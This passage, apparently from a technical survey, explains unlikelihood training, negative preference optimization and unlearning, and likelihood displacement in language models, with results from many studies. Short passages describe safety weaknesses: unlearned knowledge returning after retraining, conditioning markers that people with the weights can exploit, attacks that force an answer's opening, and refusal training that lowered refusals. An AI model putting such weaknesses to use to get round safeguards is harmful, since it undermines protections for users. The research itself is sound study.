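The sequence-level form, which penalises repetition in the model's own output, had a larger effect than the token-level form, although it took only 1,500 training steps on top of an already trained model. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both forms to the ordinary one in 41 of 50 comparisons. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling, which already reduces repetition, crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both forms in 47 of 80 comparisons, which could be chance, while other language researchers preferred it in 30 of 36.

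In another test, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in the model's output. With greedy decoding, duplicates on a separate set of texts fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, while the proper list reduced them to 13.0%. So a random list gave more than half the benefit, probably because the output was so repetitive that a random token was often a repeat. Penalising a random 90% gave no benefit with greedy decoding but helped with beam search.

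The method also worked on GPT-2 Medium, where duplicates fell from 50.6% to 4.2%. However, the model predicted text somewhat less accurately than it did after ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles (perplexity 18.49 versus 15.82).

### Overused words and contradictions in dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the loss to chat models. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who devised contrastive decoding.) To reduce overused words, they multiply each word's penalty by

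$$p_{\text{model}} \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{human}}}$$

where the two probabilities are the word's share of the model's recent output and of human text. Words that the model doesn't overuse get no penalty. They sorted words into four classes by how often people use them, and measured each class's share of the model's output.

| | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
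| Human text | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | – |
| Usual loss | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 |

The strongest penalty brought frequent words down to the human level. Most of their lost share went to words of medium frequency, which ended up above the human level, while the rarest words hardly gained. This is expected from the gradient, which pushes up tokens that are already fairly likely the most.

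To reduce contradictions, Li and colleagues used pairs of sentences that people had already labelled as consistent or contradictory. They trained on the consistent pairs with the usual loss and penalised every token of the second sentence in each contradictory pair. In one test, the model was given a remark that included "I do not like running though". Before this training, its perplexity was 25.5 for the reply "I love running" and 29.9 for "I despise running", so it slightly favoured the contradiction. Afterwards, the perplexities were 226.9 and 9.4.

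Across the test set, the original model ranked a neutral reply above a contradictory one only 18% of the time, probably because contradictions share so many words with the sentence they contradict. Training raised this to 78%. In full conversations the rise was smaller, from 37% to 70%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

These tests rank prewritten sentences, so they don't show how often the model contradicts itself when it writes freely. The original model also hadn't trained on the consistent pairs, which may account for some of the gain. Training on those pairs can't easily explain all of it, because perplexity on contradictory sentences rose from 12.5 to 248.9, and Hong and colleagues found that training on good answers alone tends to make similar bad answers more likely.

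### Interference between unwanted tokens

The token-level list grows with the passage and can reach hundreds of entries. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, point out that the entries interfere with one another, because penalizing one unwanted token raises the probability of all the others, including those on the list.

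Suppose two unwanted tokens, A and B, have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. The usual loss and B's own penalty each push B's logit down by 0.1, but A's penalty pushes it up by 0.1 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.4, so it rises overall. Jiang and colleagues also object that the penalty promotes irrelevant tokens. Both objections are correct for the penalty by itself. In the full loss with $\alpha = 1$, the usual term prevents both problems unless the model is confidently wrong. If one unwanted token dominates, unrelated tokens rise only when its probability exceeds one half, and other listed tokens rise only when it exceeds two thirds.

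Their alternative compares logits directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{c \in C_t} e^{\,z_c - z_{x_t}}\Big)$$

This term is added to the usual loss, and the unwanted tokens are drawn only from the last 60 tokens. The term's formula includes only the correct and unwanted tokens, so it always pushes the unwanted ones down and never changes the logits of the rest.

On GPT-2 Small with greedy decoding, the share of duplicate four-token sequences was 50.9% with the usual loss, 14.4% with both forms of unlikelihood and 0.8% with the contrastive loss. Human text had 1.1%. Perplexity on 512-token texts was about the same for unlikelihood (18.9) and the contrastive loss (18.7), but on 50-token texts it was 27.4 for unlikelihood and 64.0 for the contrastive loss. Human ratings of quality did not differ significantly between the two after Jiang and colleagues removed highly repetitive outputs.

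Their attempts to tune unlikelihood training support the worry about replacements. At a higher learning rate, the training reduced repetition further, but the model began to write strings of unrelated words.

Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, make the stronger claim that the loss can lower the probability of the correct token when $q$ is above 0.5. They reason that training shrinks the size of the gradient, but training follows the gradient's direction, which always pushes the correct token up. Their own method still did better than token-level unlikelihood in their tests. It trains the model more strongly to predict words that are new to the passage. It cut duplicate word pairs from 50.0% to 21.5%, compared with 36.3% for token-level unlikelihood, and raised perplexity less.

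### Penalising harmful text or labelling it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared unlikelihood training with a method that doesn't train the model to make any text less likely. They trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The three aims, tested separately, were to avoid toxic text, to avoid revealing personal information, and to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text.

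Unlikelihood training applied the usual loss to acceptable segments and penalised every token in bad ones. Conditional training applied the usual loss to all segments but put a marker before each one, labelling it good or bad. A model trained this way learns to write both kinds of text, and the user gets good text by starting it off with the good marker.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and it was the only method that ranked among the best compromises between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. Unlikelihood reduced toxicity considerably but had little effect on personal information or code style. It also left the model trained against toxicity very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, whereas the conditionally trained model did slightly better at this than one trained with the usual loss. Unlikelihood had the lowest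 scores on a programming test, though conditional training also lowered scores there.

Unlikelihood training won one comparison, in which Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that provoke bad output. After ten rounds, the unlikelihood model was by far the most resistant to prompts for toxic text but the least resistant to prompts for personal information. Penalizing particular tokens may work for toxic text and not for personal information because toxic text relies on a fairly small vocabulary, while a name or an address can consist of almost any tokens.

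The same scorers labelled the training text and judged the output, so a model could improve its score by learning their mistakes. The toxicity scorer was trained on Jigsaw comments, whose labels are biased against African-American English.

### What later work has kept

Labelling was soon used in a large model, Google's PaLM 2 (2023), which Korbak and colleagues cite as getting good results on toxicity with markers on only part of its pretraining data. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), Wang, Finlayson and colleagues object that a model trained with these markers still learns to write the bad text. Anyone who has the weights can manipulate the markers to make the model produce that text.

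They leave toxic sentences in the training text so that the model learns to understand them, but don't reward it for predicting them. In one version the toxic tokens get no loss, and in another they get the unlikelihood penalty. They tested both on OLMo 1B, a small open model. On harmless Reddit posts, perplexity was 17.14 without loss on toxic tokens and 17.91 with the penalty. Training on harmless Reddit sentences alone gave 17.19, so the penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. They had already limited the penalty to sentences that a classifier was almost certain were toxic, because penalizing a wider set of sentences did more harm.

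In a second test, the model had to learn facts about invented authors without writing their names. It wrote names in 34.3% of answers after ordinary training, 4.1% when the names were left out of the loss, and 1.5% when they were penalized. Most of the reduction came from no longer training the model to produce the names, and the penalty added only a little more.

Recent uses of unlikelihood training mostly keep the formula but shorten the list of penalised tokens. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) trains a model to translate sentences into a formal language, and penalises only those of its 32 most likely next tokens that the language's rules forbid. *Pivot-SD* (2026) penalises only selected tokens in failed answers, since a failed answer often contains correct algebra.

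Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, penalise every token of wrong answers in which the model was confident, with a small $\alpha$. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 20.2% accuracy on six mathematics tests. Choosing better positive examples raised this to 26.2%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 25.6%. On a 7-billion-weight model, the penalty lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 37.0%. They keep the penalty mainly to make the model's answers more varied before reinforcement learning.

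Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, bring back a deliberately bad model to make the list. They prompt a frozen copy of the model to reason carelessly, and penalise a token only if this prompt makes it more likely. With $p$ as the probability from the model in training, the penalty is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_{\text{careless}} - p_{\text{normal}})}{2 - p}$$

They chose this form because they expect the original penalty to cause exploding gradients when $p$ is near 1. The original loss does grow without limit there, but *Structural Automata* proves that the total size of the gradients on the logits never exceeds twice the probability of the unwanted tokens. The problem is that these gradients are largest on tokens the model is sure of, which are often punctuation and grammar. The new form makes them about a hundred times smaller at $p = 0.99$.

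Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics tests rose by 7.5 points. But a copy distracted by irrelevant Wikipedia articles worked about as well as a careless one, so the gain doesn't seem to depend specifically on careless reasoning.

Pei and colleagues also added a term that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself. Without this term, training collapsed after about 120 steps. Negative preference optimization includes the comparison with a frozen copy in the penalty itself.

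## Negative preference optimization: training on bad answers alone

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, trains a model on unwanted answers without showing it better ones. Zhang and colleagues devised it in 2024 to make a model forget particular texts without destroying the model itself, as gradient ascent tended to do. At about the same time, Duan and colleagues developed a closely related loss to make models less harmful in general.

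### Why gradient ascent collapses

If a model gives an unwanted token probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the token's logit is $1-p$. Ordinary training raises the logit in proportion to this gradient, so the push fades as the model learns. At $p = 0.99$ the gradient is only 0.01. Gradient ascent lowers the logit by the same amount, so it pushes weakly while the token is still likely and hard once the token is almost impossible. At $p = 0.01$ the gradient is 0.99, and it does not shrink as $p$ falls further.

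All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so training against an answer that the model no longer gives also changes the answers it should still give. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, model utility soon dropped to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble one that never saw the unwanted text. Stopping early can help, but the right time to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

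Unlikelihood training avoids this problem because it pushes an unwanted token down less as the token's probability shrinks. NPO works similarly on whole answers, pushing each one down less the further its probability has fallen since training began.

### The NPO loss

DPO trains on the difference between the chosen answer's shift and the rejected answer's shift. Zhang and colleagues delete the chosen answer's shift, which leaves $-\log\sigma(-\beta\,s(y))$ for an unwanted answer $y$. They then multiply by $2/\beta$:

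$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)\Big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference model is the model before unlearning, so $r$ starts at 1 and falls during training. The loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,W\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

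Gradient ascent has the same formula with $W$ fixed at 1. The table shows how $W$ falls when $\beta = 0.1$. Its last two columns come from a simplified calculation in which each step of gradient ascent lowers the answer's log-probability by 1 and each step of NPO lowers it by $W$.

| $r$ | $W$ | Steps to get there, gradient ascent | Steps to get there, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $e^{-10}$ | 0.54 | 10 | about 14 |
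| $e^{-50}$ | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
| $e^{-100}$ | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

Because $r$ is the product of the changes to all the tokens, it can be tiny even when each token's probability falls only modestly. For a 50-token answer, $r$ is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, when each token keeps 82% of its original probability, and $e^{-50}$ when each keeps 37%.

The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly $W$ shrinks as $r$ falls. At $\beta = 0.5$, $W$ has fallen to 0.013 by $r = e^{-10}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ approaches 1 for every $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

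Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this pattern for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two possible outputs and a single layer of weights. After $t$ training steps, gradient ascent has moved the weights a distance proportional to $t$, while NPO has moved them a distance that grows only with the logarithm of $t$, so NPO slows down but never stops. The proof assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, and that the examples point in nearly unrelated directions, so unlearning one hardly affects another. Answers from a language model share grammar and vocabulary, so the theorem doesn't show that NPO is safe for language models.

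### The TOFU experiments

The main test was TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors invented by GPT-4. A model can learn about these authors only by training on the collection. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. For comparison, they trained another model only on the remaining authors.

Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles this comparison model. For each question about a forgotten author, the truth ratio compares the probability a model assigns to the correct answer with the probabilities it assigns to similar wrong ones. A statistical test compares the two models' truth ratios and gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.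 This standard is lenient because a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference. Forgetting 1% of the authors involves only 40 questions, and some older methods also passed at that size.

Model utility combines nine scores for questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO scored above 0.05 on forget quality. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the authors the model should remember. Gradient ascent failed even though Zhang and colleagues scored each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which favours unstable methods.

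Models trained to reply "I don't know" about the forgotten authors also gave that reply to common-sense questions. Models trained using NPO with a retain loss made fluent but false statements about the forgotten authors and answered other questions correctly.

### Why the retain loss also improved forgetting

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the retain loss, which is meant to protect utility, also improved forgetting. Forget quality rose as they increased the loss's weight from 0 to 2. Between 2 and 5, forget quality fell while utility kept improving.

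*Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning* suggests that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. A model that was never trained on facts about an author still answers in a normal sentence, such as one naming a birthplace, but gets the place wrong. NPO by itself lowers the probability of the whole answer, including the grammar and phrasing it shares with thousands of other answers. The retain loss restores that shared phrasing, so the result looks more like the model that never saw the facts. If the retain loss has too much weight, NPO has too little influence to remove the facts.

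With a retain weight of 5, the method passed 0.05 even when forgetting half the authors, and with a weight of 12 it passed when forgetting 90%. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases. But the model had learned all these facts in a short round of fine-tuning. Harmful behaviour that a model learns throughout pretraining may well be harder to remove.

### From forgetting facts to avoiding harm

Unlearning targets a known list of texts, whereas alignment has to change a model's answers to prompts that nobody has listed. Duan and colleagues wanted to do this using only human-labelled bad answers. They noticed that deleting the chosen answer from DPO leaves $\log(1+r^\beta)$, which is the NPO loss apart from a constant factor, but expected it to damage the model. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), puts the model's own answers in the empty place:

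$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(y_k) \;-\; \alpha\, s(y_r)\right)\right]$$

Here $y_r$ is the human-labelled bad answer, $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are answers sampled from the model, $s$ is again the shift in log-probability from the reference model, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the bad answer. Averaging over $K$ samples limits the damage if one of them is harmful.

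They tested D2O on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with bad answers to about 14,000 prompts and $K = 11$. Reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original Alpaca's. GPT-4 could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% doesn't mean a model usually lost.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against Alpaca |
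|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| NPO-like loss on bad answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on the whole dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO with the model's own answers as chosen | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
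| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

The NPO-like loss did about as well as DPO on human-labelled pairs, which supports Duan and colleagues' complaint that the chosen answers in this dataset are too noisy to be of much use in training. D2O did much better than either, and it reduced harmfulness more than DPO did when trained on the whole dataset, which has about 23 times as many human labels. D2O's accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 38.6%.

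However, D2O also relies on comparatively good answers, which the model generates itself and nobody labels. To sample these answers, Duan and colleagues gave the model instructions that included moral guidance. Without these instructions, harmfulness barely improved, from 1.36 to 1.09.

Adding better examples mostly affected helpfulness. Duan and colleagues added self-corrected answers, which GPT-4o had checked for quality, when training Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness hardly changed (−15.13 to −15.35). On Alpaca, D2O without such answers had lowered helpfulness.

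The harmfulness scorer was trained on the same family of data that supplied the bad answers, so it may make every method trained on those answers look less harmful than it is. Two human raters, who judged answers to 200 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, also found D2O the least harmful and about as helpful as DPO on the whole dataset.

### Problems with the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), a group that includes three of NPO's four inventors, argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that comparing each answer with the reference model misdirects NPO's updates. At the start of training $r$ is 1 for every answer, so $W$ is also 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. Much of the damage to utility happens in these early steps, before $W$ falls and slows the updates.

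Answer length makes this worse because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. While all the weights are near 1, long answers therefore contribute most to the gradient. When NPO unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern on artificial sequences, whose length they could control.

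Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides by length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+g^{\beta}\big)\Big], \qquad g = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $g$ is the geometric mean of their probabilities. The weight becomes $2g^\beta/(1+g^\beta)$ divided by $|y|$. An answer that the model never knew well has a low $g$ from the start and gets only a weak push.

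On TOFU, forget quality rose from 0.79 with NPO to 0.99 with SimNPO, and utility rose from 0.57 to 0.58. These differences are small. The forget quality scores are p-values, and both are far above 0.05, so neither method shows a detectable gap from the comparison model. The methods differ more clearly on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. The table gives scores for news articles on a scale from 0 to 100.

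| Model | Reproduces forgotten articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

NPO almost entirely stopped the model from reproducing the articles word for word, but the model retained most of their content. Its score on articles it was supposed to retain also fell by nearly a third. SimNPO removed more of the content and lowered that score slightly less.

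Because SimNPO removes the reference model, nothing in its loss keeps the model being trained near its starting point. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their utility, even with a retain loss.

### Penalising only the words that matter

An unwanted answer consists mostly of harmless words. In "The author was born in Kuwait City", only "Kuwait City" reveals anything, but NPO penalises the whole sentence. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found that a model's utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 when they used NPO to make it forget 5% of the TOFU authors.

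They first had GPT-4 mark the unwanted words and applied NPO to those alone. Utility still fell by 74%. The model got worse at predicting the general words, even though the loss no longer targeted them. Adding ordinary training on these words slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

Zhou and colleagues blame the softmax for the rest. Training can lower a token's probability by lowering its own logit or by raising the logits of other tokens, and NPO does nothing to prevent the second. (In preference training, a related shift of probability to other answers goes by the name of likelihood displacement.) Their replacement compares logits instead of probabilities:

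$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\bar z_{\text{ref}} - \bar z_\theta\big)\Big)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit of the unwanted words under each model. Together with ordinary training on the general words, this kept most of the utility and matched NPO's forget quality. In principle a model could satisfy the new loss by lowering every logit equally, which changes no probabilities at all, but the measured forgetting shows that this wasn't the main effect.

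A small language model can choose the words. Zhou and colleagues also tried DistilBERT, which predicts each word from the question and the rest of the answer. If it predicts a word correctly, the word counts as general. This works for facts because they are hard to guess. It would be harder to apply to bad advice, where every word may be ordinary but the sentence as a whole is harmful.

### How NPO compares with newer methods

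NPO is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, with an added term to keep the model close to the original on retained data. On a 0-to-100 average of utility and forgetting, NPO scored 64, 60 and 61 for forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU. The paper's own method scored 78, 73 and 74. Gradient ascent with the same added term scored 56, 18 and 28, so NPO's advantage over ascent still holds on a newer model and larger forget sets.

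NPO's rank depends heavily on the measure. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on a 1-billion-weight Llama model, with 27 tuning runs for each. The privacy score measures how closely the model matches a retrained one on tests that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so it is low if any of them is low.

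| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

NPO's forgetting score is higher than the retrained model's, which means it made the answers too improbable. Their unusually low probability can itself reveal that they were in the training data. If the combined score leaves out privacy, gradient ascent with a retain loss comes first at 0.87, while NPO gets 0.69 and SimNPO 0.49. That ranking puts NPO above the retrained model it is supposed to imitate. Dorna and colleagues also selected the tuning runs by forgetting and utility alone, which favoured runs that forget too much. Excessive forgetting matters less if the aim is to stop a harmful behaviour rather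 than to hide what was in the training data, provided utility stays high.

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) ran about 2,400 settings across eight tasks, rather than judging each method by one tuned model, and compared how much utility each method kept at each level of forgetting. The paper's own method, PINT, trains the model's internal activity to carry no information about the next token of a forgotten text. PINT averaged 0.95 out of 1, and none of the six older methods, including NPO, averaged above 0.90. On the news articles in MUSE, with every method, the model lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as a model retrained without them.

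They also found a flaw in TOFU that inflates NPO's utility score. After unlearning with NPO, the model scored higher than the original because the retain loss trains on answers that are also in the utility test.

Another complaint is that NPO doesn't teach a model what to answer instead. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, instructed to withhold the unwanted facts. The model in training writes its own answers without that instruction and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. At first, the teacher's probabilities discouraged only the opening tokens of an unwanted answer, much like those of the chat models that Bach and colleagues attacked by forcing the opening of an answer. A short round of fine-tuning on refusals extended the effect to later tokens. Pang and colleagues report better forgetting and utility on TOFU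 than the other methods they tested, including NPO and SimNPO.

Shkabrii and colleagues argue against training models to refuse. A model that had never seen the data would answer as usual and get the facts wrong, so refusing is a new behaviour, and later fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo it. But for private facts, a refusal may be better than a confident falsehood about a real person. Under NPO, whether the model refuses or gives a false answer depends on the retain loss and on which responses already have high probability under the model.

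### Unlearned knowledge can return

The NPO loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to certain answers, so it can be low while the knowledge behind those answers remains in the model. Dorna and colleagues tested this by briefly retraining unlearned models on the forgotten material, as Wang and colleagues did with their robot. Many of the models recovered the material faster than a model that had never seen it. In some, measured knowledge rose after the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, which adds no information about the material. The test covered models produced by eight unlearning methods, so the weakness isn't specific to NPO.

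Fan and colleagues found that NPO's forget quality declined after brief retraining on part of the forget set, while SimNPO's declined more slowly. NPO was most vulnerable when the retraining used short answers, which it had unlearned least well.

A model can also retain detectable knowledge that its answers no longer show. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a simple classifier on other text to predict the next token from a model's internal activity, then applied it to the forgotten answers. The classifier recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from NPO or any other method they tested. *H2DF* (2026) notes that apparent forgetting can fail under stronger tests. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which rephrasing the questions raised some unlearned models' scores tenfold.

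Most of this evidence is about facts, and harmful behaviour may not return in the same way. But D2O also acts only on the probabilities of answers, so a low harmfulness score after training doesn't show that the model has lost the ability or the tendency to give harmful answers.

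## Likelihood displacement: where the probability goes when an answer is pushed down

A penalty on a bad answer lowers its probability but doesn't specify which other answers gain. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that by default, if the bad answer is already unlikely, the most likely answer gains probability and nearly all the others lose it. They call this the squeezing effect.

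### One training step by hand

Suppose a model can give only four answers, each a single token with its own logit. The least likely answer, D, has probability 0.01. One step of gradient ascent with step size 1 pushes D down, lowering its logit by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and raising each other logit by that answer's current probability.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Multiplier | Product | Probability after |
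|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 2.014 | 1.410 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 1.221 | 0.244 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 1.094 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.372 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 1.756, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. B and C become less likely because their multipliers are below 1.756, even though their logits rose and nothing penalised them. A's probability rises by 0.103. Only 0.008 of that comes from D, and the rest comes from B and C.

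Pushing down a likely answer has a different effect. The same step against A lowers its probability from 0.70 to 0.595 and raises the other three, to 0.280 for B, 0.113 for C and 0.012 for D.

For small steps, a simple rule covers both cases. When training pushes down answer $k$, another answer $i$ gains probability if

$$p_i + p_k > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The sum on the right is near 1 when one answer has nearly all the probability and small when many answers are about equally likely. Here it is 0.538. When D is penalised, the left side is 0.71 for A but 0.21 for B. When A is penalised, it is above 0.70 for all the others. The rule reproduces the pattern Ren and Sutherland describe, in which the most likely of the other answers always gains, and the rest lose more when the model is more confident or the penalised answer is less likely.

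### Squeezing in language models

Preference data often comes from people or from other models, so the model in training may assign both answers in a pair a low probability. Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models with DPO on 5,000 such pairs. The rejected answers lost probability, as intended, but so did the chosen answers, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated answers.

Ren and Sutherland looked for where the probability went by tracking the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answers. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer when strung together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability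 on them is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that take images as well as text. Squeezing occurs there too when the rejected answer is an easy one to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO's own weighting reduces the push on such pairs, but often not by enough.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers are more likely when DPO begins. Before DPO, the extra fine-tuning made the model slightly worse, and its answers won about 47% of comparisons with those of a model trained the usual way, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four passes of DPO, its answers won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

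### Training on refusals that made models refuse less

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability during preference training. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as a rewording of the chosen one. The paper showed that the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

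The main test used two open chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a collection called SORRY-Bench. An automatic judge marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal over another.

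The training aimed only to increase refusals, but Gemma's refusal rate on these prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop was similar on prompts held back for testing. The rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of answers that complied.

The same thing happened in a much simpler test, where a model was trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

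| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

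Displacement was harmless in the last row, where the two words have opposite meanings. In the other three rows, the two words have similar meanings, and some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

### How similar answers cause displacement

Razin and colleagues trace likelihood displacement to how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. A token's logit is the dot product of its list and the hidden embedding. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list. The subtraction cancels what the two words have in common, which is most of their meaning, and the remaining direction may point towards "Yes".

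Suppose each token's list has only two numbers, and the first represents agreement. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), and moving the embedding by that amount raises the logit of "Yes" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and leaves that of "No" unchanged. If the probabilities start at 0.80 for "No", 0.15 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", they become 0.42, 0.58 and 0.004. The DPO loss improves because "No" is now 118 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which helps "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

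For longer answers, let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen answer, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair by

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. A high score means that lowering the rejected answer's probability is likely to lower the chosen answer's too. To test the score, researchers used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In the main results, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict displacement.

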